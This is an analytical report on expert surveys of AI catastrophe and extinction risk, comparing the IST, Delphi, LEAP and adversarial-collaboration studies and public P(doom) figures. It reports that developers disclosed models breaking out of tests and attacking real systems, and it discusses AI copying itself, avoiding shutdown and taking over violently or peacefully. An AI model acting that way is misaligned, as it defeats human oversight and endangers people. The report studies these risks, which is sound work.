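Respondents gave a median probability of 33% that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and 87% gave at least 10%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so working in national security is a poor predictor of a person's answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the press release for the survey, describes the 33% as the share of respondents who expected this to happen. That is a different claim, since someone who gives an event a 33% chance expects it not to happen.

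The respondents were much less worried about mass death. The survey defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people, and 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of AI causing one by 2050. About a quarter gave 10% or more. The median must be below 5%, because 60% of respondents gave a lower chance than that.

Most respondents therefore seem to think that people could lose control of AI without millions of deaths. Ignoring the difference in deadlines, someone who gave a 33% chance of losing control and a 5% chance of a catastrophe would believe that a loss of control has at most about a 15% chance of ending in catastrophe. The press release describes loss of control as AI operating beyond human control with no way to regain it. An AI system that copied itself across the internet and could never be fully deleted might qualify even if it did little harm.

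These answers allow a limited comparison with LEAP. Any disaster that kills more than 10% of humanity also kills more than 10 million people, so the larger disaster can't be more likely. If 60% of the national-security respondents gave less than 5% for 10 million deaths by 2050, at least 60% should also give less than 5% for LEAP's global catastrophe by that date. When LEAP's experts assumed rapid progress, at least half gave 5% or more. The national-security respondents were not asked to assume rapid progress, but 63% expected systems resembling AGI by 2032. The comparison doesn't suggest that they fear mass death from AI more than LEAP's experts do, and they may fear it less.

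### Risk and tolerance

The most prominent result of the IST survey, by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, sounds more alarming: 61% of those who answered both questions put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the acceptable level as the threshold respondents would set for continuing to pursue American leadership in AI.

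The 61% is the share of people whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe equals or exceeds the chance they would accept. An official who estimates 1% but would accept only 0.5% is included. A colleague who estimates 20% but would accept 25% is not, although she thinks catastrophe is twenty times as likely. Someone who answered zero to both questions would also be included.

The result suggests that many officials think the country is taking more risk than it should, but it can't show that most of them consider a catastrophe likely. IST opened its press release with this finding but left out that most respondents put the chance of a catastrophe below 5%. A funder's or sponsor's concerns can affect which results get attention even if they don't affect the answers.

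The respondents worried most about deliberate misuse. When they ranked threats to American security, 72% put misuse of AI by adversaries in their top three, and 39% included people gradually handing decisions over to AI. AI researchers in the University College London survey also named malicious use more often than any other worry, so the two professions' priorities look similar.

Specialist knowledge may matter more on narrower questions. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, 70% of the 25 respondents with expertise in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons expected AI to meaningfully increase the risk of biological weapons development within three years. One contributor was surprised that they were more likely to expect this than the biologists he or she usually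 talks to, including those who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. This is one person's impression, but biologists have relevant knowledge about this step in the argument for extinction risk.

The survey closed just before several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and attacked real computer systems. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, expects those incidents would have influenced the answers, so the survey works best as a baseline of views before the disclosures.

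### The Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these studies to focus on AI risk. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries and from industry, universities, government and civil society. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland ran the study in late 2025 and published it in June 2026, with funding from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

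The researchers used the Delphi method, with three rounds of questions. The experts rated a risk and explained their reasoning, then saw the other participants' anonymous ratings and reasons and could revise their own answers in the next round. Suppose a participant gives false information a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe because she counts any disputed election as one. After reading how others understood the scale, she might lower her answer to 15%. The method removes this kind of misunderstanding but leaves real disagreements in place.

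Anonymity also limits the influence of public profile. In an open meeting, junior researchers might defer to a Turing Award winner, but in a Delphi study they don't know which comments are his. The repeated rounds make it harder to compare professions, though, because economists and engineers who agree in the final round might have started far apart and persuaded each other. A fair comparison would need their first-round answers.

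The experts rated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be over the next five years, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 if governments and companies took no additional measures. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, followed by 21.0% for the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks and 18.0% for the concentration of power.

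### Why "catastrophic" does not mean extinction

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for a global catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35%. The Delphi study's 21.5% is about 60 times as high. Different definitions of catastrophe could explain most of that gap. Saeri and colleagues counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to something intangible, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The tournament's death threshold was about 800 times as high as theirs, and harm can meet their financial threshold without any deaths.

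The Forecasting Research Institute notes that losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's experts see a one-in-four chance that those losses will be $93 billion or more in 2031. Such losses would be terrible for the victims but would have almost nothing to do with human survival.

The Delphi experts gave inequality and unemployment, as well as environmental damage, more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, even assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Few people would read the inequality estimate as a forecast of human extinction.

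The reported percentages are means, while most of the extinction estimates in other studies are medians. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) also warns against combining the 24 percentages into a total, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, a single attack with an AI-designed pathogen could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

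Press coverage can omit these details. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that experts saw a 20% chance of AI either acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons or doing harm "that could kill millions". A reader could easily conclude that the experts had estimated the chance of millions of deaths, though some may have been thinking mainly of financial losses.

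LEAP's question about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage is a closer match, because it has the same financial threshold. LEAP's experts gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The Delphi experts gave similar or slightly higher figures for several individual risks, although their threshold for deaths was far higher. They may have been more worried than LEAP's experts, or the use of means and the inclusion of intangible harms may have raised their figures. In either case, the Delphi results belong with forecasts of expensive disasters, not extinction.

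Saeri and colleagues report the experts' answers only in aggregate, so readers can't tell from the paper whether people in government were more worried than people in industry. The sectors it compares, such as finance and health care, are the ones AI might harm, not the ones where the experts work. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public. If the files record where each participant works and what they answered in each round, other researchers could check whether professions differed and whether discussion reduced the differences.

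### Which results can be compared

Some of these surveys involved the same people. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and LEAP and worked on the IST survey. Tkeshelashvili, who led the IST survey, also co-authored the Delphi paper, and many of its authors took part as experts. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected teams would be.

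None of the rows in the table estimates the risk of extinction. Rows with the same letter concern the same outcome and deadline, and a dash means no other row is directly comparable. The LEAP rows marked A still need some caution, because the LEAP experts had to assume a particular pace of AI progress and the tournament's forecasters did not.

| Group | Outcome caused by AI | Answered in | Deadline | Result | Comparable rows |
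|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2022 | 2100 | Median 2.13% | A |
| Tournament AI experts | More than 10% of people die within five years | 2022 | 2100 | Median 12% | A |
| LEAP experts, assuming slow progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | May–June 2026 | 2100 | Median 2% | A |
| LEAP experts, assuming rapid progress | More than 10% of people die within five years | May–June 2026 | 2100 | Median 10% | A |
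| LEAP experts | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | May–June 2026 | 2050 | Median 62% | B |
| LEAP superforecasters | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | May–June 2026 | 2050 | Median 70% | B |
| LEAP public sample | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | May–June 2026 | 2050 | Median 35% | B |
| National-security professionals | At least 10 million deaths | April–July 2026 | 2050 | 40% gave at least a 5% chance | – |
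| National-security professionals | AI operates outside human control | April–July 2026 | Within ten years | Median 33% | – |
| Delphi experts | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | Late 2025 | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% | – |

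## The beliefs behind the disagreement

People in the same profession can give estimates of AI extinction risk that differ by a factor of a thousand, so their beliefs about AI may matter more than their job titles. Differences over when powerful AI will arrive seem to explain only a small part of the disagreement. In a 2023 study, worried and sceptical forecasters both thought powerful AI would very probably arrive by 2100, but their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe differed by a factor of 167. They disagreed mostly about what such AI would do and how people would respond.

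### Two parts of an estimate

We can write a person's estimate as the product of two probabilities:

Risk by 2100 = (chance that powerful AI arrives by 2100) × (chance that it then causes a catastrophe by 2100)

"Powerful AI" here means, as in the 2023 study, AI that outperforms people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The second probability covers everything that happens after it arrives, including whether people can control it, whether anyone misuses it and how governments react. The formula leaves out catastrophes caused by weaker AI, which would need a separate term.

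The two parts aren't fully independent. Powerful AI that arrives in 2035 would have 65 years to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but if it arrives in 2095 it would have only five. Someone who expects it late may therefore give a lower second probability, even if they think it would be just as hard to control.

LEAP's median estimates of the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 are 2% with slow AI progress and 10% with rapid progress. If two people accept both figures, disagreement about pace can make their own estimates differ at most fivefold, which happens when one is certain that progress will be slow and the other that it will be rapid. If one instead gives rapid progress a 10% chance and the other 90%, with slow progress as the only alternative, their estimates are 2.8% and 9.2%, just over a threefold gap.

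People's actual opinions about the pace of AI progress are harder to put into this calculation. LEAP's experts gave 23% for rapid progress, but *Introducing LEAP* now explains that this figure is the share of panellists they expected to choose that description of AI in 2030, which isn't quite the same as a probability.

AI timelines also poorly predicted safety specialists' views of the risk. Among attendees of the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, the correlation between timelines and risk estimates was only −0.25, so timelines accounted for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

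### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why and try to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 as a follow-up to its tournament. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. A journal article, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

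The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. The sceptics had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts in particular dangers. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI, and the institute expected them to put the chance above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them. Several also had strong forecasting records, so credentials didn't completely separate the two groups. Because the institute chose people for their opinions, the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far apart their professions are.

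Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read essays arguing that AI could be extremely dangerous, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists. Participants debated online. Every two weeks they also held a video call with a member of the other group, in which the two had to summarise each other's views.

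Rosenberg and colleagues defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted only if it began before 2100 and kept the world's population below a million, or its annual economic output below $1 trillion in 2022 dollars, for at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
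| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Median chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |

Dividing each group's final median by its figure in the last row gives the second part of its estimate, the chance of an existential catastrophe if powerful AI arrives. That chance is about 0.13% for the sceptics and about 23% for the concerned group. The whole 167-fold gap between the groups comes from this part.

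A different definition of arrival would change that result. Participants also gave the year by which AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070 was 43%, compared with 2% for the sceptics, and every sceptic gave a lower probability than every concerned participant. Sceptics argued that many important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that cost or political decisions could prevent powerful AI from being widely used.

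Suppose, using invented figures, that the sceptics give AI a 10% chance of becoming the main force by 2100 and the concerned group gives it 80%. The groups would then differ eightfold on the chance of this happening, but still about 21-fold on the chance of extinction if it does.

The debate changed few minds. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did this because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously, not because of the sceptics' arguments. Scholars in other fields also report mixed results from adversarial collaborations like this one. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

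Both groups could summarise the other side's main arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments is unlikely to explain the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence for this "moderate" in one place and "strong" in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, since the team had only 22 participants and didn't directly ask them whether the other side had understood their arguments.

### Catastrophes the definition leaves out

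One critic thought the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes they expected from an AI takeover. For example, AI systems could seize control, kill billions of people and keep the rest alive in a booming economy. They could also gain power peacefully, through trade and diplomacy, until humans no longer had any say. Neither outcome would meet the definition, although many people would call both existential catastrophes.

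The researchers replied that they had wanted a broader definition but struggled to write one precise enough for forecasting. Their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. The researchers also pointed to a second question about whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median forecast was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

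This reply deals with violent takeovers but not peaceful ones. The question about AI becoming the main force comes closer to covering peaceful takeovers, but it also includes futures in which people willingly leave decisions to AI that serves them well.

The second question also helps to locate the disagreement. The sceptics' estimate for existential catastrophe was about an eighth of their estimate for 60% of people dying, while the concerned group's was five eighths. Disagreement about whether such a disaster would lead to existential catastrophe therefore accounts for roughly a fivefold difference between the groups. The remaining 32-fold difference comes from disagreement about whether AI would kill most people.

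### The search for cruxes

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the team looked for questions that would have answers by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 questions and about an hour each on four. For each question, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and how likely they would consider existential catastrophe if the answer were "yes".

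The team then calculated each person's estimate after a "no". Suppose Alice puts the risk at 20%, gives a 35% chance of a "yes", and would raise her estimate to 28% after a "yes". The "yes" case contributes 35% × 28%, or 9.8 points, to her 20%. The other 10.2 points come from the 65% chance of a "no", so her estimate after a "no" is 10.2% ÷ 0.65, or about 15.7%.

A useful crux needs a reasonable chance of happening as well as a large effect. The sceptics' low estimates limited how much they could expect to change their minds. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would be inconsistent to expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%.

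The table gives medians for some of the questions. Before considering the questions, the concerned group put the risk at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.10%.

| What might happen by 2030 | Concerned: chance of this | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance of this | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
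| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to the alignment problem | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI by 2100 at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

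The first question was the best at bringing the groups together, ranking as the most effective for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. In one typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant with the alias Yael put it at 22.9%. After a "yes", Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, leaving them about 30 points apart. After a "no", Yael would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. If the chance of a "yes" is 22%, a compromise between their forecasts, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before (Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.5). On the team's logarithmic measure, the question removes about 5% of the pair's disagreement.

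Blake and Yael would expect to agree slightly more, mainly because Yael would become less worried if years passed without evaluators concluding that models have all three abilities. The incidents that AI developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 are relevant, but a "yes" requires evaluators to reach that conclusion.

The answers to other questions would drive the groups further apart. If the alignment researchers didn't become less worried, the concerned group would become more worried, while seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates either way. Learning whether the world economy would grow by 15% in a single year before 2070 would also tend to widen the gap. The concerned group would learn more from that answer than from the answer to any question due to be settled by 2030. After a year of such growth, ten participants would raise their estimates of catastrophe,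 eight would lower them and four would leave them unchanged. Some took such growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

For each group, the most informative question that would be resolved by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. This suggests that the groups differ in whom they trust as well as in what they believe about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues think that if people the participants trust changed their minds, participants would mainly take it as a sign of important new evidence rather than simply conform.

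### Longer horizons

The groups agreed much more when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of disasters. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population, or reduce average wellbeing to below 4 on a ten-point scale.

| Period | Sceptics' median | Concerned group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
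| At any time in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The gap on this broader question was less than fivefold, even for the period before 2100. Many sceptics expected serious trouble from AI, but later and in forms that humanity would survive. Several sceptics described even a 1% risk as high.

The largest disagreement was about AI acting on its own. The median probabilities of an AI intentionally causing extinction by 2100 were 12% and 0.02%, a 600-fold gap. For extinction through human misuse of AI, they were 0.5% and 0.03%, a 17-fold gap.

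### Why a median is not a person

These comparisons treat each group as one person who holds all its median beliefs, but there may be nobody who holds that combination. The sceptics' medians for the three periods add up to 39.6%, although their median for the whole thousand years was 30%. In the ten-minute version of the question about evaluators, the concerned group's median risk was 20% after a "yes" and 12% after a "no". A person whose current estimate was 25% could not consistently give both estimates, because their estimate would fall either way.

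The LEAP example has the same problem. The median answers of 2% and 10% may come from different experts, and an individual's estimate might rise twentyfold with rapid progress or not at all. The fivefold increase applies to someone who accepts both medians, and the pace of progress could have a larger effect on someone else's estimate.

The 167-fold gap also depends on using medians. The ratio of the groups' final means was about 52. The most worried sceptic and the least worried member of the concerned group almost agreed, ending at 2% and 2.4%.

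### Control, response and starting points

Beliefs about control are the most promising explanation for the remaining disagreement. Concerned participants expected instrumental convergence in advanced AI and thought nobody knew how to prevent it. Sceptics accepted that it could happen but saw no convincing reason to think it likely, and wanted evidence of it in real systems. Field found a similar division between people who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

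The groups also disagreed about how society would respond to AI. Sceptics thought people would notice the danger and react. They gave a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% in the concerned group. Concerned participants feared that competition would make developers careless. One of them lowered their risk estimate from 60% to 30% during the project, partly because politicians and the public had started paying attention. Beliefs about society's response can therefore change an estimate quickly, although concerned participants often predicted that new policies would hardly affect theirs.

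The third possible source of the disagreement is the starting point people use when judging something unprecedented. Sceptics started from humanity's long survival and the slow pace of most change. Concerned participants started from the many large animals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. People with different starting points can still disagree after interpreting the same evidence identically. Suppose one person starts with a 0.1% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe and another starts with 25%. Both then see evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The first should move to about 1% and the second to about 77%.

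This may be why discussion achieved so little. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people with the same starting probabilities cannot disagree once their estimates, and their rationality, are common knowledge. The theorem doesn't apply to people who start from different probabilities, and real people aren't perfectly rational.

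Moderate disagreements about individual steps can also produce very different estimates of the overall risk. Sceptics tended to see extinction as the end of a long chain of events. If a catastrophe requires five steps, and a person gives each a 25% chance once the previous ones have happened, the overall probability is about 0.1%. At 75% per step, it is about 24%. These results are close to the groups' opening medians, though neither 25% nor 75% is an extreme estimate for a single step. Concerned participants often reversed the argument and said that survival required many things to go right.

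### Does job title still matter?

Anyone who knows both parts of a person's estimate can calculate the overall risk that person assigns, so knowing their job title adds nothing. A fairer test would separately measure beliefs such as when AGI will arrive, whether people could switch it off and whether governments would act in time. Researchers could then check whether engineers and economists with the same beliefs give the same estimates of extinction risk.

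The survey after the 2022 tournament partly tested this. When respondents assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the gap between AI experts' and superforecasters' estimates narrowed only from about ninefold to sixfold, so group membership still helped to predict the estimates. But the survey didn't hold constant respondents' beliefs about control or society's response.

Even a complete test would need careful interpretation, because expertise can change beliefs. Suppose 80% of AI experts and 20% of other people believe that advanced AI would be hard to control. Everyone who believes this puts the risk at 10%, and everyone else puts it at 1%. The average estimate is 8.2% among experts and 2.8% among other people. But experts and non-experts who agree about control give identical estimates, so an analysis that adjusts for this belief will find no effect of expertise, even if expertise caused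 the difference in belief.

Whether that conclusion is right depends on how the experts came to hold their belief. If the whole difference in belief came from working on AI, expertise raised their average estimate by 5.4 percentage points, and the adjustment removed a real effect. If they already held the belief and chose their careers because of it, expertise had no effect on their estimates.

Adjusting for beliefs can also create a misleading difference between experts and non-experts. Suppose some people decide that AI is hard to control after studying it, while others believe it because they are pessimistic about most things. Among people with this belief, the non-experts will tend to be more pessimistic and may give higher risk estimates than the experts. Studying AI would then appear to make people less worried, even if it had made all of those experts more worried.

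## Prominent researchers and public commentators

No published study appears to relate people's estimates of extinction risk to their citations, awards or media appearances. The closest evidence is a survey from 2012 and 2013, in which the most-cited AI researchers gave much the same answers as less prominent ones. Media fame may predict extreme views better than scientific fame does, because journalists have reasons to quote people who are very alarmed or very dismissive.

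### The most-cited researchers

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, sent a short questionnaire to four groups: the 100 most-cited living AI authors, according to a Microsoft search engine in May 2013; members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers; attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI; and attendees of a conference on AGI and its risks.

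Respondents had to assume that machines would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They then assigned probabilities totaling 100% to five long-run outcomes, as in AI Impacts' later surveys. The worst was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

| Group | Replies | Average for "extremely good" | Average for "extremely bad" | Median year for a 50% chance of such machines |
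|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most-cited authors | 29 of 100 | 20% | 8% | 2050 |
| Greek association | 26 of about 250 | 31% | 6% | 2050 |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 43 of 88 | 17% | 18% | 2048 |
| AGI conference | 72 of 111 | 28% | 24% | 2040 |

The most-cited authors and the Greek researchers make the fairest comparison, because both groups mainly do technical work but differ greatly in prominence. Their average estimates for existential catastrophe were only two percentage points apart. If one of the 29 most-cited authors had answered 0% instead of 60%, the gap would have disappeared. The AGI audience's average was three times that of the most-cited authors. Interest in AGI therefore predicted a person's answer much better than citations did.

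The groups were too small to rule out a moderate effect of prominence. Müller and Bostrom don't report how much individual answers to this question varied. If the standard deviation was 15 points, the true average for the most-cited authors could plausibly be from six points below the Greek researchers' average to ten points above it.

The most-cited authors also gave the least probability to extreme outcomes. Their average probabilities for "extremely good" and "extremely bad" add up to 28%, compared with 37% for the Greek researchers and 52% for the AGI audience. If this pattern is real, more famous scientists tend to have slightly more moderate expectations.

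Most of the famous authors didn't reply, however. Müller and Bostrom wrote personally to 17 of them to find out whether their views differed, but only two more responded. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his criticism of AI and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part because he considered the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. The averages therefore leave out his view, although journalists could still quote him.

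Other studies of eminent researchers looked at when powerful AI would arrive, not at whether it would be dangerous. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, the paper on AI Impacts' 2016 survey, compared respondents' forecasts with their citation counts. Researchers whose citation counts were one standard deviation higher on a logarithmic scale expected a wait about 10% shorter for high-level machine intelligence, with a plausible range from 30% shorter to 17% longer. Region made a far larger difference. The combined forecast was 30 years among researchers educated in Asia and 74 years among those educated in North America. The survey team also asked about extremely bad outcomes, so it could test whether citation counts predict those answers too, which would be the most direct evidence yet on whether scientific prominence predicts concern.

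Also in 2016, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni polled Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a title reserved for distinguished researchers. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, notes that 80 of them (41%) replied, including Geoffrey Hinton. More than nine in ten thought superintelligence was over 25 years away or would never arrive. Etzioni's article appeared under a headline claiming that experts didn't consider superintelligent AI a threat, although respondents could have expected it to be distant and still considered it a serious danger.

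A new survey of the most-cited authors could give quite different results. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, only about 40% of respondents chose neural networks, the technology behind today's leading systems. Their success has also changed who is famous. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio as the most cited living scientist. LEAP's panel includes highly cited computer scientists, but its published risk forecasts don't show their answers separately.

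### What well-known people have said

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hinton has put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10–20%. Bengio said in 2023 that there was a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. LeCun, whose estimate is below 1%, told the *Wall Street Journal* in October 2024 that the idea of AI becoming a threat to humanity was "complete B.S." He argues that today's language models cannot plan or understand the physical world well enough to pose such a threat.

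Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, is the best-known pessimist. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists his estimate as above 95%. His prediction is conditional. In their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares predict that everyone will die if somebody builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, and Yudkowsky campaigns to stop that from happening.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, is harder to place on a scale from 0% to 100% because he is sceptical about how capable current AI is but worried about the harm it could do. In a March 2023 essay, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he argued that unreliable AI in wide use could contribute to terrorism, pandemics or even nuclear war. He thought many people could die, but perhaps not everyone.

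Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects to numerical estimates of AI extinction risk. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, he and Sayash Kapoor argue that a trustworthy probability needs either a record of similar past events, which insurers have for car accidents, or a well-tested theory, which astronomers have for asteroid impacts. Nobody has either for extinction from AI, so they regard the published figures as feelings expressed as numbers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it.

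On 28 September 2026, Hinton, Bengio and 20 co-authors published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a warning about self-improving AI. The co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Andrew Barto, another Turing laureate. The paper argues that AI systems could take over most AI research within a few years. Better systems would do more research, which would produce still better systems, until years of progress took months or less.

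Progress would keep accelerating if the AI workforce grew faster than research got harder. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of past progress whose central estimates favour acceleration. With full automation and no other obstacles, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months. They also describe what could slow this down, including shortages of computing power and data, tasks that AI can't do, and months-long training runs.

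The paper describes extinction as the most extreme result of losing control of such systems, but gives no probability for it there. It also describes the possible effects as uncertain. Someone could sign it whether they put the probability of extinction at 1% or 50%. The paper does give a recent indication of Hinton's thinking. According to 董's article *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, on a Chinese financial news site, Hinton wrote on X on 3 October that many leading researchers had only recently begun to believe that an intelligence explosion could come soon.

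The Romanian news site HotNews.ro notes in *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* that LeCun didn't help write the paper. That alone is weak evidence of his views, since thousands of other researchers didn't help write it either.

Other eminent scientists dispute the central mechanism, in which an AI keeps improving itself without help. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, argues that existing systems do something very different, improving particular components under human direction. He compares this with attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists can make many parts of a cell but can't get them to sustain one another. His doubts deserve an answer, but his reputation as a mathematician comes from work on black holes and equations, so it is weak evidence about how quickly AI research can be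 automated.

Signatures on open letters are an equally poor substitute for estimates. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study based on a survey of some of the earliest signatories, even the experts the institute had personally invited didn't agree with every line. People signed for a range of reasons, and many were not certain that AI posed an existential risk.

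### Why three laureates can't establish a trend

Two of the three 2018 laureates are worried and one is not, but three people are far too few to show whether most of the field's leading scientists are worried. If only 30% of comparable scientists were worried, a random group of three would contain exactly two worried people 19% of the time. If 90% were worried, this would happen only slightly more often, 24% of the time.

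The three are not a random sample either. They shared a prize for closely related work, and LeCun was once a postdoctoral researcher under Hinton. This common history makes their disagreement better evidence of what fame doesn't explain. All three won the prize and are very highly cited, so neither the prize nor citations can explain the gap between 20% and nearly zero. They differ in what they believe about AI, such as whether anyone could control systems much more capable than today's.

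A few more names would still be too few to show what academics in general think. Snoswell and colleagues report that *The Conversation* asked five academics whether AI poses an existential risk, and three said no. Even if editors had picked the five at random, the true share of academics who would say no could be from about 15% to 95%. A yes-or-no question also doesn't show how large each academic thinks the risk is. An academic who put it at 2% might answer "no" because it is unlikely, or "yes" because it is too high to ignore.

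### What P(doom) lists leave out

Published lists of P(doom) figures include more people and give each one a number, but the numbers often refer to different events. Paul Christiano gave probabilities for several outcomes in his April 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, and most lists quote only the largest.

| Person | Figure | What it refers to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10–20% | Human extinction | Within three decades |
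| Bengio | 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" | None given |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation | None given |
| Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly damaging its future | Within ten years of powerful AI |
| Christiano | 20% | Most people dying | Within ten years of powerful AI |

The table doesn't show that Christiano is more than twice as worried about extinction as Bengio, even though it lists 46% for Christiano and 20% for Bengio. Christiano puts the chance of most people dying at 20%, and Bengio's 20% could include disasters that many people survive.

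Lists even give different estimates for the same person. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts Hinton's estimate at about 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts it at 10–20%. Both figures come from Hinton, who has said that his own impression is above 50%, but that he gives 10–20% after accounting for colleagues who think the risk is smaller. If the lower figure already reflects LeCun's doubts, averaging it with LeCun's own estimate counts those doubts twice.

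Small differences can also matter a great deal near the ends of the scale. Field gives Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99%, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives it as 99.9%. The first figure implies a 1% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which is ten times the 0.1% chance implied by the second.

Selection is a deeper problem with P(doom) lists than the meaning of the numbers. Unlike the respondents in AI Impacts' surveys, the people listed don't come from a defined population. They have to be well known and willing to state a number, which excludes Narayanan and anyone else who thinks such numbers are meaningless. The compiler also has to notice the statement and think it worth including.

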